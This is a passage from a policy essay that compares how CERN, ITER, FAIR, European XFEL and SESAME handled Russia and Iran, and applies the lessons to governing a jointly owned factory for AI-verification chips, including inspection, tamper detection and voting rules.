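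| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2022 | Council suspends Russia's observer status and rules out new collaborations |
| 25 March 2022 | Council suspends joint committees and events, and stops admitting new people from Russian and Belarusian institutes |
| 16 June 2022 | Council declares that it intends to end the agreement with Russia when it expires |
| Early 2023 | The large experiments agree to leave the names of Russian and Belarusian institutes off their papers |
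| 15 December 2023 | Council votes to end the agreements with both countries |
| 27 June 2024 | Cooperation with Belarus ends |
| 30 November 2024 | Cooperation with Russia ends |

The Council took its first decision 12 days after the invasion. In its resolution, CERN (2022) cited its Convention's ban on military work and noted that all 23 member states had just voted at the United Nations to deplore the invasion. By late March CERN had also stopped exchanging money, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus.

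Russian scientists already working at CERN with valid passes in mid-2022 could keep using them until the agreement expired more than two years later. CERN's director-general at the time, Fabiola Gianotti, said the June declaration left "the door ajar" for cooperation if conditions allowed, according to Courthouse News. The delay also gave the experiments time to train replacements for the Russians.

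The agreement with Russia would renew automatically for another five years unless one side gave at least six months' notice, according to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022). If the Council had done nothing, Russia would have stayed until late 2029.

CERN does not publish its votes. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), a translation of an article by the Russian science outlet T-invariant, cites a report that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained in December 2023. If so, at most 17 of the 23 member states voted to end the agreement. The June 2022 declaration needed the votes of two-thirds of all member states, or 16. If the same rule applied in December 2023, two more abstentions would have defeated the motion.

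The December decision also ended the memoranda under which Russian institutes took part in individual experiments. CERN (2023) said it did not affect Russian citizens who worked for institutes elsewhere. The Russian foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). But Mikhail Kovalchuk, the president of the Kurchatov Institute, said that most of the Russian specialists at CERN worked for his institute and that getting them back was "a gift". He also said in 2026 that Russia would take up posts in ITER's management.

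### The argument over author lists

A paper from one of the collider's large experiments can list thousands of authors and their institutes. After the invasion, several Russian institutes issued statements supporting it, and Ukrainian physicists did not want to be listed alongside them.

In ZN.UA's *False Neutrality Of Russian Science*, Ukraine's representative at CERN recalls that by late summer 2022 the Ukrainians could either sign papers alongside institutes that backed the war or stop signing papers altogether. They campaigned for a third option, and the experiments held back publications while the argument continued.

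In early 2023 the collaborations voted for a compromise that let the scientists keep credit for their work but denied it to their institutes (CERN, 2023). Authors from Russian and Belarusian institutes, and from Dubna, would still appear by name, with a personal identification number. Instead of naming the institute, the paper would describe it as "covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN". Journals would receive the full list but not print it.

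The Ukrainian representative describes this as a victory. As an associate member, Ukraine had no vote on the Council, but its delegate attended Council meetings and its physicists worked in every large collaboration. The representative also says that a Ukrainian suggestion led the Council to extend its restrictions to the Dubna institute in March 2022. Ukraine has no comparable place in ITER.

### What the break cost CERN

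About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked with CERN before the war, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Several hundred of them belonged to the Dubna institute and could stay. By September 2024, the decision to end cooperation affected fewer than 500 people at other Russian institutes, according to Dawn (2024), and about 15 Belarusians had already lost access. CERN has some 17,000 researchers.

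About 90 of the Russians stayed at CERN by finding jobs with institutes in other countries. Colleagues helped them look, giving priority to those who ran essential equipment or could not safely go home, such as people who had signed statements against their government. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to the data for a year to finish their theses.

The money was easier to replace. Russia had paid about 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, or 4.5 percent of the cost of running the collider's experiments. It had also promised equipment for the collider's upgrade, which CERN's spokesman valued at 40 million francs. CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, gave a figure of 50 million for the accelerator and the experiments together. Even 50 million is about 4 percent of what the member states now pay CERN in a year.

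The spokesman expected no delay to the upgrade. The heads of the four largest experiments were less sure, saying there would "clearly be effects", according to Research Professional News' *Preparation of Large Hadron Collider upgrade will be affected, say experiment heads*. The main difficulty was probably losing expertise, since a physicist who has spent ten years on a detector knows things about it that nobody has written down. Mnich thought the experiments had passed on this knowledge in most cases, but allowed that science might suffer in some.

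By then Russia and Belarus had already delivered most of what they made for the collider, and CERN still has all of that hardware. In the early 2000s, for example, workers melted down more than a million brass shell casings from Soviet Navy stocks and machined the metal into parts for the CMS detector. A Belarusian factory won an award from CMS in 2003 for its work on the same kind of part, according to CERN's *Belarus* (2024).

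### Why Dubna was an exception

The Dubna institute is an international organization with 16 member countries, so it has its own agreement with CERN. In March 2022, CERN suspended the institute's observer status and ruled out new joint projects, but put off a decision on the agreement. The agreement was due to expire in January 2025 but would renew automatically for five years unless one side gave six months' notice, as CERN (2022) noted in a separate resolution.

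In June 2024, just before the deadline for notice, the CERN Council voted on whether to end its agreement with Dubna. Thirteen of the 23 member states were in favour, according to T-invariant's sources, three short of the required two-thirds. The agreement therefore renewed automatically. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed ending the agreement. A vote in March had also failed, and T-invariant's sources said Germany's abstention had been decisive in that vote.

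CERN's spokesman defended the exception by pointing out that several countries jointly run the institute, but Russia provides nearly 80 percent of its budget and 93 percent of its employees, according to Physics Today. A week before the vote, Vladimir Putin visited Dubna and praised the institute, saying that joint work by science and industry was crucial to Russia's security.

Some physicists hoped that the Dubna institute could give their Russian colleagues a "neutral flag", as T-invariant's *Political particle accelerator* (2024) put it. *A Science4Peace initiative* (2024), an appeal by scientists against the break, also asked for cooperation to continue through international bodies such as the institute. According to Meduza, Kovalchuk called the idea a Western scheme and forbade the scientists under his control from joining the institute to get back into CERN.

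The agreement should now run until January 2030. The restrictions of March 2022 remained in place after the vote, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, so only people who already worked with CERN can take part. CERN's spokesman called the remaining relationship symbolic. That seems to understate it, because 321 of the institute's scientists are still associated with CERN and the institute helps process the collider's data, according to Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research ‘deeply embedded’ in Russia’s military efforts*.

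In a 2026 report, Tetiana Berger-Hrynova, a Ukrainian-born particle physicist in France, argues that the institute trains people and develops technology for the surrounding arms industry, including a cruise missile plant in the same city. Ukraine imposed sanctions on the institute in August 2025. By mid-2026 none of Ukraine's partners had done the same, according to United24 Media's *Russian missile tied institute faces scrutiny after sponsoring physics conference in Brazil*.

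### Two machines in Germany

European XFEL, near Hamburg, produces extremely short X-ray flashes that let scientists film chemical reactions. It belongs to a German company whose shareholders are research bodies and governments, and was set up under a convention that the governments signed in 2009. According to T-invariant's *Non-free laser on free electrons*, Russia paid for 27 percent of its construction, which would be about €350 million of the €1.3 billion total. According to the company's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), Germany pays more than half of the costs, and DESY, a German national laboratory, owns most of the shares.

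On 22 March 2022 European XFEL announced that it was ending cooperation with Russian organizations and would accept no new proposals from them. But Russia remained an owner, and *Jahressabschluss EuXFEL 2023*, the company's accounts for that year, still lists the Kurchatov Institute as a shareholder. In 2024 a spokesman said Russia's share of the running costs had fallen to about 17 percent because a new formula took account of how much each country used the machine. He did not say whether Russia was paying. Russia could therefore still owe money for a machine its institutes could not use, and the company planned no compensation.

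A member of a joint chip factory could similarly keep its shares and its vote but be unable to send its engineers inside. It would then have lost its main reason to trust the chips.

FAIR is a particle accelerator under construction in Darmstadt, also owned by a company based on an international convention. Rosatom, which also runs Russia's work for ITER, holds 17.45 percent of it. That share represents a contribution of €252.8 million, according to *Umgang mit Mehrkosten*, a 2023 reply by the German government to questions in parliament.

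On 17 March 2022, FAIR's other European shareholders announced that they were suspending cooperation with Russia immediately (FAIR 2022). India, also a shareholder, did not join the statement. Russian institutes had been making components for the accelerator and its experiments. FAIR cancelled their contracts to comply with EU sanctions and ordered replacements, mostly in Europe. It also asked independent lawyers whether it could remove Rosatom as a shareholder. They found no grounds in international or company law, so Rosatom is still a shareholder.

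The cost of this is hard to determine. FAIR was already over budget, and in 2023 Germany's federal government and the state of Hesse put up €518.2 million to continue construction, expecting the other shareholders to pay part of it later. By March 2024 Russia had paid none of it, and the German government considered talks with Russia about it impossible, according to the Bundesregierung's *Umgang mit den Mehrkosten*. FAIR's convention does not oblige anyone to pay for overruns. The government classified its answers on which parts Russia had failed to deliver and how large a gap Russia had left in the budget.

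### Iran and Israel at SESAME

SESAME, a source of intense X-rays in Jordan, opened in 2017. Its members include Iran, Israel, the Palestinian Authority, Pakistan, Turkey and Cyprus, several of which do not recognize one another. It is an intergovernmental organization modelled on CERN and set up under UNESCO's auspices.

Iran stayed in SESAME despite assassinations and sanctions. In 2010 assassins in Tehran killed two Iranian physicists who had links to the project, and Iran blamed Israel. Banking sanctions later prevented Iran from paying much of the money it had promised. The other members could manage without the money because no important part of the machine depended on Iran. Germany had donated an old accelerator from Berlin, and the European Union had paid for the main ring's magnets through CERN.

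SESAME's members stayed together even though none of them could withhold a vital component. It probably helped that the project cost little and that outsiders provided much of the equipment. But this evidence comes from years of hostility and sanctions, before Iran and Israel began attacking each other directly in 2024.

### Comparing the explanations

| Facility and partner | Legal tie | What the partner supplied | Formal position | Work together |
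|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN and Russia | Five-year agreement, observer status | 2.3 million francs a year; up to 50 million in equipment still to come | Lost | Ended in 2024 |
| CERN and Dubna | Five-year agreement, observer status | Scientists, equipment, data processing | Agreement kept, observer status suspended | Continues, with no new projects or people |
| European XFEL and Russia | Convention and company shares | 27% of construction costs | Still a shareholder in the 2023 accounts | Stopped in March 2022 |
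| FAIR and Russia | Convention and company shares | Components; a 17.45% share | Kept | Stopped in March 2022 |
| ITER and Russia | Treaty membership | 25 of the machine's systems; 9.1% of construction | Kept | Continues |
| SESAME and Iran | Membership | Money, partly blocked by sanctions | Kept | Continued under sanctions |

The legal explanation, based on treaty membership, accounts well for Russia's formal position. Russia kept its place wherever it was a member or shareholder and lost it where it had only an agreement that either side could end. But its shares in FAIR and European XFEL did not oblige its partners to keep working with it. An agreement with an end date does not guarantee a break either. CERN ended its agreement with Russia but kept a very similar one with Dubna because, by the reported counts, at least three more governments voted to end the agreement with Russia than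 the one with Dubna.

The German cases, FAIR and European XFEL, support Lapenko's argument about political will more than CERN does, because their owners could not expel Russia but still stopped working with it. ITER's members could perhaps have done something similar, for example by cancelling contracts with Russian firms and refusing Russian deliveries. Instead, EU governments chose to exempt ITER from part of their sanctions, but not FAIR or European XFEL, although those also rest on agreements between governments. Sanctions law therefore cannot fully explain the difference, because the same governments wrote it.

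A plausible reason ITER kept working with Russia is that it still needed Russian parts. CERN had most of its Russian equipment already, and European XFEL was finished, but ITER was still waiting for its Russian ring magnet and much else. FAIR was also under construction and expecting Russian components, yet it cancelled the orders. It could do so because European firms could make everything it needed, whereas replacing Russia's parts for ITER would have taken years. The time needed to replace missing parts therefore seems to matter, not simply whether parts are missing.

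**Money already spent** doesn't explain the difference, because governments had put large sums into all of these projects by 2022. At European XFEL it may even have made the break easier, because Russia had already paid for its share of the construction and its partners could keep using the facility.

Fear of helping the Russian military does not explain why CERN ended cooperation with Russia and ITER did not. ITER had more reason for that fear, because its members share sensitive know-how, such as how to handle tritium, while CERN publishes its results. CERN also kept its ties with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, which is near manufacturers of cruise missiles. Different projects also treated the same Russian partners differently. Rosatom lost its contracts at FAIR but kept them at ITER. The Kurchatov Institute's scientists lost access to European XFEL, but the institute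 signed a new cooperation agreement with ITER in 2026.

The distribution of votes fits the pattern fairly well. At CERN, Russia had no vote and every member state had condemned the invasion. European states held most of FAIR and European XFEL, with Germany as the host and the largest payer. ITER's members were divided over the invasion, and a campaign against Russia would have made it very difficult to reach unanimous decisions, such as choosing a director-general. A majority wanted to end the Dubna agreement, but the two-thirds rule protected it.

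Three explanations therefore remain. Membership protected Russia's seat. ITER's other members had a reason to keep working with Russia because its parts were slow to replace, and the distribution of votes made it hard for them to do anything else. The evidence does not show which of the last two mattered more, because both favored continued cooperation at ITER. Separating their effects would require a project whose members were divided over Russia but could easily replace its parts, or one whose members were united against Russia but could not easily replace its parts, and none of these six cases quite fits either description.

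The cases are also far from independent, since five of them concern Russia and the same war, and Germany had a say in all five. Cramer argues in *Russia’s invasion has upended the politics of Europe’s largest research facilities* that the invasion eroded the political foundations of these collaborations in general, so governments may treat the next crisis differently. In every case, the partner in trouble was a minority owner or an outsider. Russia's largest share was the 27 percent it paid towards building European XFEL, so none of the cases resembles a chip factory that the United States and China own equally.

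## What a chip factory demands that a research machine does not

ITER's product is knowledge, and its builders can sometimes work around a late part. A chip factory would make a scarce product, run around the clock and depend on suppliers who could secretly corrupt its chips. It may therefore need stricter rules in areas where ITER and CERN could leave them loose. Some specialists would rather inspect ordinary chip factories than build a joint one, and one has designed a system in which rival states don't need any chips that they all trust.

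### Sharing out the chips

The ITER Agreement has detailed rules on licensing inventions but none on dividing a product, because ITER does not make one. A fab's owners would have to decide how to divide the chips each month, and whether an owner that broke the AI agreement would still get its share. If the fab made AI chips, each owner would want as many as it could get.

Verification chips would cause less rivalry, since a state needs only enough of them to monitor its equipment. But one owner could still use them to put pressure on the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND, estimates that precise checks might take one monitoring device for every AI chip in a data centre, or millions of devices. If the agreement banned new data centres from running without them, an owner that could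 delay deliveries could hold up the other's whole AI industry.

Dividing the factory's chips would strain the voting rules most, because neither of two equal owners could outvote the other over deliveries. CERN's return coefficients divide up orders to suppliers, so they offer no model for dividing a factory's output.

### Equipment with something hidden in it

When ITER receives a sector of its vacuum vessel, inspectors can measure whether the edges are straight. Inspectors at a fab would also have to look for tampering that a supplier had tried to hide in a contributed machine, its control software or a circuit design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks this kind of tampering as the more serious threat from a hostile state, because one hidden alteration can spread through an entire production run. Ordinary factory tests would probably miss it, since they check that a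 chip does its job, not whether it does anything else.

Contributions in kind to a fab would raise security questions. ITER treats silence as approval under its 2012 arrangement with the United States, but a fab could not.

A second supplier helped ITER when Europe fell behind on the vessel. In a fab, a second supplier would double the number of companies to check, but Baker and colleagues note that running the same computation on devices from different suppliers may expose a hidden function in one of them.

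Paying in cash, as CERN's members do, would let the owners choose suppliers together, but they might have few to choose from. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### Recipes that belong to companies

A fab puts each wafer through hundreds of steps, and the exact temperatures, timings and chemicals make up its process recipe. Chipmakers keep these recipes secret even from scientists who mean no harm. *How non-disclosure agreements hinder chip research*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's Cursor, reports that researchers who use commercial foundries must sign agreements that stop anyone else from reproducing their work, so journal reviewers can judge only whether a result seems plausible.

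At ITER, the treaty's intellectual property annex can treat a secret coating as an exception. But nearly the whole process at a fab would be background intellectual property, and most of it would belong to companies that had not signed the treaty. A Chinese engineer checking for tampering would want to see each step in detail, and that detail would also help China build a better fab of its own.

Baker and colleagues accept that thorough checks may require large disclosures. They think companies may lose less from these disclosures than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the industry's leading AI chip know-how. This argument is unlikely to persuade a company whose secrets have not been stolen.

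An older process would make this easier, because its recipes are worth less and the owners could buy the machines from more than one company. The monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues describe should be as simple as possible, so they may not need the latest technology. The auxiliary processor that Petrie and colleagues propose is more demanding, because all of an AI chip's traffic must pass through it.

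### One owner can stop the line

ITER could wait months for its Russian magnet, but a chip factory can tolerate much less delay. Its machines need regular servicing by their makers' engineers, and the factory uses up gases and chemicals, some of which do not keep for long.

When the United States tightened its chip export controls in October 2022, American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker, within days. In July 2019, Japan began requiring individual export licences for three materials that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers kept producing because they had stocks and Japan went on to grant licences, but they had to search urgently for other suppliers.

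ITER's rules work too slowly to protect a chip factory from a sudden loss of staff or supplies. A member leaving ITER must give one to two years' notice, but a co-owner of a chip factory could withdraw its service engineers on the day it gave notice. Mediation at ITER can take 90 days, and the factory might run out of something essential before then. A clause like the ITER treaty's exception for national export law would even make it legal to withhold the staff or supplies.

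Dependence might also keep the owners together, as it seems to have done at ITER, since they would need each other's supplies for as long as the fab ran. But in a crisis, each could threaten to withhold its supplies.

### How soon the chips would be needed

A fab takes less time to build than ITER, which is taking decades. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and was producing chips in volume there by the end of 2024. But TSMC was repeating a process it already ran in Taiwan, with suppliers it knew.

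Rival owners would first have to negotiate a treaty and then check every machine. If they began talks in 2027, took two years to agree and spent five building and checking the plant, the first chips would appear in 2034. Delays at ITER make physicists wait, but a delay at a verification fab would force the states to postpone their AI agreement or rely on other ways of checking it.

### Inspecting an ordinary fab

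The quickest alternative is to send inspectors into existing fabs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible within a year. Inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and stock audits to check how many chips a plant could make, where they went and whether they had the agreed features. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could be present at all times, and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals on nuclear material as a precedent.

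Arms control offers an even closer precedent. American inspectors spent about two decades outside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory, checking any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

A missile is easy to recognize, but inspectors counting chips at the gate of a fab could not see a circuit hidden inside one. To find hidden circuits, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that small teams of experts from each country study the designs and test a few randomly chosen chips.

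Baker and colleagues describe such a test, in which technicians strip a chip layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the result with the agreed design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so they suggest examining different layers of several identical chips at once, or only the part that handles security. They list automatically matching a scanned layout to its design among the problems that still need research. If the chip's designer is also under suspicion, experts must check the agreed design for hidden functions too.

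The test destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a fraction *p* of the chips is bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1 percent are bad and inspectors test 300, that chance is about 5 percent. A clean sample of 300 therefore gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent are bad, however many chips the fab has made. In a run of a million, almost 10,000 bad chips could still go undetected.

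An alteration in the shared design would affect every chip, so inspectors could find it by examining a single chip. But the formula assumes the microscope always shows the alteration, and a capable state would try to hide it.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford study, examines the threats at each stage from design to manufacture and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends combining several and applying the strictest checks to the chips whose corruption would do the most damage. Because chipmakers are secretive, the study also proposes neutral third-party inspectors and ways of sharing data that protect companies' secrets. For example, a fab might prove that a production step stayed within agreed limits without disclosing the settings.

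Large buyers are already looking for ways to check their chips. In *Chip Traceability Viewpoint*, a set of industry presentations, Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues (2026) said that cloud companies must confirm their hardware is authentic and cannot do it alone. One of the presenters, IBM's Effendi Leobandung, described a way to check a chip using production-line data, without destroying it. The American military has explored similar checks with a commercial foundry for a chip in its GPS receivers, according to the US Air Force's *MQA Report*. In August 2026, the US National Security Agency published a catalogue of threats to custom chips and the first of three planned levels of assurance, according to the chip company Rambus.

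These methods suit a buyer that broadly trusts the factory. A rival could not rely on production data if the other side's engineers controlled the instruments, so it would need its own people or sensors on the production line. Joint ownership is one way to arrange this, although it would not improve the microscopes.

The proposal from Ilhan and colleagues also depends on finding neutral inspectors, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that all the major powers would ever trust the same body. Baker and colleagues think a third party might be easier to trust with secrets, but it could take longer to set up and would lack a great power's intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest a national verification office that hires foreign citizens to conduct interviews.

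Reserving the strictest checks for the most important chips would save money, but verification chips would need the full set. Even the full set would make tampering harder without proving that none had happened. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sets a more modest standard, based on nuclear inspections, under which the checks only have to ensure that an attack leaves evidence somebody can find later. The risk of being caught later might deter a state that wants to stay in the agreement, but not one about to leave it.

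### The case for doing without trusted chips

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to advanced processors that two rivals can both trust. To earn that trust, a chipmaker would have to prove that its processors contain no hidden alterations. Researchers have made one such alteration by changing only the impurities in the silicon, without adding circuits or changing the layout. Cankaya considers this kind of alteration nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

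Nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". If that is right, jointly owning a fab would not let rival states prove that its chips have no vulnerabilities.

Others are less pessimistic. Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that a focused microscope search can find even some very subtle alterations. A reader of the draft argued that testing a chip's random numbers would reveal the alteration Cankaya describes.

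Cankaya's alternative is for each side to use its own chips and check the other's results. Suppose China wants to monitor an American data centre:

1. A Chinese device reads the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and turns it into hashes, short codes that identify data without revealing it.
2. A fibre splitter sends a copy of each outgoing code to the Americans. They calculate the same codes from their own records, so they would notice if the device sent anything else.
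3. American equipment retransmits the signal to remove any message hidden in its timing or light. Another splitter lets the Chinese device confirm that the Americans passed the codes on unchanged.
4. China later picks some of the codes at random, and the Americans must feed the data behind them into a sealed room inside the data centre.
5. In the room, American, Chinese and third-party computers each repeat the original computation and check it against the rules. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

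The two sides only need to trust simple parts, such as the splitter, which can be just two strands of glass fused together. It contains no logic, and either side can examine one in a laboratory.

The sampling formula also applies here. According to Cankaya, if 3,000 checks find no violations, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of the computations broke the rules, however large the data centre. The system should cost less than 10 percent of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1 percent, and take weeks or months to deploy. Neither country would have to reveal a process recipe or depend on the other for supplies. If the design works, it removes the main reason for a joint fab.

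### What Cankaya's design still needs

Each side still needs chips that it trusts. Cankaya assumes that a state cannot trust any chip it did not make and assemble at home. The United States and China could probably meet that standard for simple devices, but most countries would have to rely on an ally. Optical equipment also needs sophisticated signal processors, and Cankaya acknowledges that securing their supply takes years, even for one country's own use. That delay makes it hard to have a system ready in months, unless the two sides accept ordinary components and use several makes to catch a fault in any one.

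The design also requires strict physical security, because the sealed room would contain programmable Chinese computers working on American secrets, and even a few leaked bits could matter. Guards, cameras and sensors would have to monitor who entered the data centre, what they touched and whether the servers gave off suspicious radio or sound signals. Cankaya has not yet worked out how to install and power the equipment safely.

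A reader commenting on the draft pointed out that the system cannot catch cheating in a data centre the other side does not know about, so both sides would need a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but left it outside the design. Somebody would still have to count chips as they left the fabs, although inspectors at the gate might be enough.

Another reader doubted that a second computer could repeat a modern AI computation exactly, because one unpredictable component in the software can change the result. Cankaya replied that tests had shown it to be practical for running finished models, and the reader conceded the point. Training is harder to repeat, and Cankaya suggests starting with finished models and auditing newly trained ones afterwards. The design is therefore weakest at checking training, which is what an agreement to cap training would most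 need it to do.

False alarms are a bigger problem. AI programs would judge whether some computations broke the rules, and they would make mistakes. A cheater could pass off violations as mistakes until the other side learned to ignore the alarms. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a procedure that always ends in a finding of error or malice, but the draft does not provide one. A trusted chip that only counted arithmetic operations would give the parties less to dispute.

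Baker and colleagues consider both approaches. They would let the inspecting state run its own computers inside a building that the other state controls, much as Cankaya would. They also consider monitoring devices with a simple, open design, whose manufacture both sides could watch. A joint production line would suit these devices well. Cankaya's approach looks like the better first step because it is quicker and avoids having to prove that a complicated chip is clean. A joint fab makes more sense later, for devices simple enough to examine thoroughly.

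### Urenco and Eurodif

Governments have shared factories with a sensitive product before, through Urenco and Eurodif, two jointly owned European companies that have enriched uranium. States worry about both the enriched uranium and the machines that produce it, because uranium used in power stations at low enrichment can be used in bombs at high enrichment.

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German energy companies share the rest. A committee of the three governments supervises the company and decides unanimously.

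Urenco keeps its technology apart from its fuel business. A separate company, owned jointly with the French nuclear company Orano, makes the centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich the uranium. Staff at Urenco's plant in New Mexico and Orano's in southern France run the centrifuges as "black boxes", without learning how to make them.

The arrangement works for uranium because a power company can measure how enriched its purchase is. No customer can confirm by testing that a chip has no hidden circuit. If the owners of a joint fab filled it with black boxes, they would protect the recipes but lose their best chance of noticing tampering.

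Urenco's most damaging leak came through a contractor. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch firm that did research for the centrifuge project. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in developing its nuclear bomb. Contractors' employees would be a weak point at a joint fab too.

In Eurodif, by contrast, France kept control of the technology and ran the only plant. It founded the company in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden, which were investors with a right to some of the fuel. Sweden soon left, and in 1975 Iran took over its 10 percent share through a joint company with France. Iran also lent $1 billion towards building the plant and expected a tenth of its output.

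After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new government halted its nuclear power programme and stopped its payments to Eurodif. It later wanted both its money back and the fuel. France refused to deliver any uranium, and the two countries did not settle the dispute until 1991. France repaid the loan with interest and Iran remained an indirect shareholder, but Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

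Iran was partly to blame for not getting fuel from Eurodif, since it had stopped paying and had no finished reactor to put the fuel in. But France had the plant, the technology and the operators, so Iran's share was of very little use once relations broke down. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. A state that lost its supply from a joint fab would have a similar reason to make its own verification chips, which the other side would not trust.

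## Applying the rules to a jointly owned chip factory

Suppose five members build a factory for verification chips in a country other than the United States or China. It costs €10 billion and has 1,000 staff. The United States and China each pay 30 percent, the host pays 20 percent, and two smaller members pay 10 percent each. The factory's charter and its responses to four crises are inferences from the ITER and CERN rules, and any figure without a named source is an assumption.

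The price is realistic for a plant that uses older technology. In Dresden, TSMC is building a fab for car and industrial chips with three European companies. One of them, NXP, expects the plant to need a total investment of more than €10 billion, produce 40,000 wafers a month and create about 2,000 jobs. Construction began in August 2024, and the plant was on schedule and within budget when its frame was finished in September 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track* (2026). The hypothetical plant has half as many staff, so it would have to be smaller or leave more work to contractors.

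Germany is subsidizing the Dresden plant with €5 billion, according to Fortune's *TSMC breaks ground on 10 billion factory in Germany* (2024). That is up to half the cost, even though the four companies own all the shares, so the other members of a jointly owned factory could probably get its host to pay more than 20 percent.

A plant of Dresden's size would make far more verification chips than anyone needs. If each wafer yielded 500 good chips, 40,000 wafers a month would yield 20 million chips, whereas Baker and colleagues expect an agreement to need millions of monitoring devices in all. The hypothetical plant therefore has two separately equipped lines, both secure enough to make verification chips. One line makes them, and the other makes ordinary industrial chips, whose sales help to pay the running costs. The spare capacity also makes it cheap to keep a reserve, because one line could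 make 10 million chips, assumed here to be two years' supply, in about a month.

### A voting rule for two rivals

Neither ITER's weighted voting nor CERN's majorities would protect the United States or China from being outvoted in this plant. If a decision needs two-thirds of the weighted votes, the other four members have 70 percent and can outvote either rival. If each state has one vote, a two-thirds majority requires four of the five members, so the other four can still outvote either rival. CERN takes most decisions by simple majority, so the three members that together paid 40 percent of the cost could outvote both rivals. Unanimity would protect the rivals, but it would also let a member with 10 percent block any decision.

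| Rule | Can one rival block a decision? | Can the host block it? | Can the two rivals pass it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half, by weight | No | No | Yes, with 60% |
| Two-thirds, by weight | No, the others have 70% | No | No |
| Four of five members | No | No | No |
| 75%, by weight | Yes | No, the others have 80% | No |
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both rivals and at least one other member | Yes | No | No |

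A threshold above 70 percent and no higher than 80 percent gives each rival a veto without giving the host one. A 75 percent rule does this only while the shares stay the same. If two new members join with 10 percent each and pay towards what the others have already spent, as CERN's Convention requires of late joiners, the American share falls from 30 to 24 percent, and the other members can outvote the United States with their 76 percent.

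It is safer to name the rivals in the rule. In the hypothetical charter, these decisions need the consent of the United States, China and at least one other member:

- the chip's design and the masks used to print it
- suppliers of any equipment, software or material that could alter a chip
- the rules for inspections
- the division of the verification chips
- the appointment of a director-general
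- new members and changes to the charter

Requiring a third consent stops the rivals from, say, keeping all the chips for themselves. Silence never counts as consent on these matters, although it can on ordinary matters at ITER.

All other decisions, including the annual budget, need more than half the votes by weight, and neither rival can block them alone. If the United States and China disagree, the winning side needs the host and one of the smaller members, which gives it 60 percent. A rival with both smaller members but not the host has exactly 50 percent and loses. Because neither rival could win these votes without the host, each would want to be sure that the host was not a close ally of the other.

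A double veto could still paralyse the plant, so the charter needs a default for each deadlock to keep the machines running even if the rivals argue for months. The current design and suppliers stay in place until both rivals agree to a change. If they cannot agree on a director-general, a deputy takes over. CERN has a similar rule: its Convention allows the Council to postpone an appointment and put somebody in charge in the meantime. If no budget passes, last year's continues.

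*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft AI treaty that also puts the two rivals in charge. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council. Few parties would have a say over changes, so that the agreement could adapt quickly. With only two members, presumably nothing would pass unless both agreed. A factory probably needs a larger council, because it depends on its host country and on countries that make chipmaking equipment.

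### Why Intelsat's votes would not work here

Intelsat, which set up the first global communications satellite network, weighted its members' votes by how much they used the network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, recommends Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all intellectual work.

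The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964, after only two years of preparation. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions also needed 12.5 percent from other members. On some matters, such as budgets and launches, the 12.5 percent fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 percent between them, so the Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them for good.

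A new agreement in 1973 capped any member's votes at 40 percent. *Article IX* (from the Japanese space agency JAXA's copy of the voting rules) gives two ways to pass an important decision. It needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes, on a board meant to have about 20. A member with 40 percent could therefore block the first way alone, but needed three allies to block the second.

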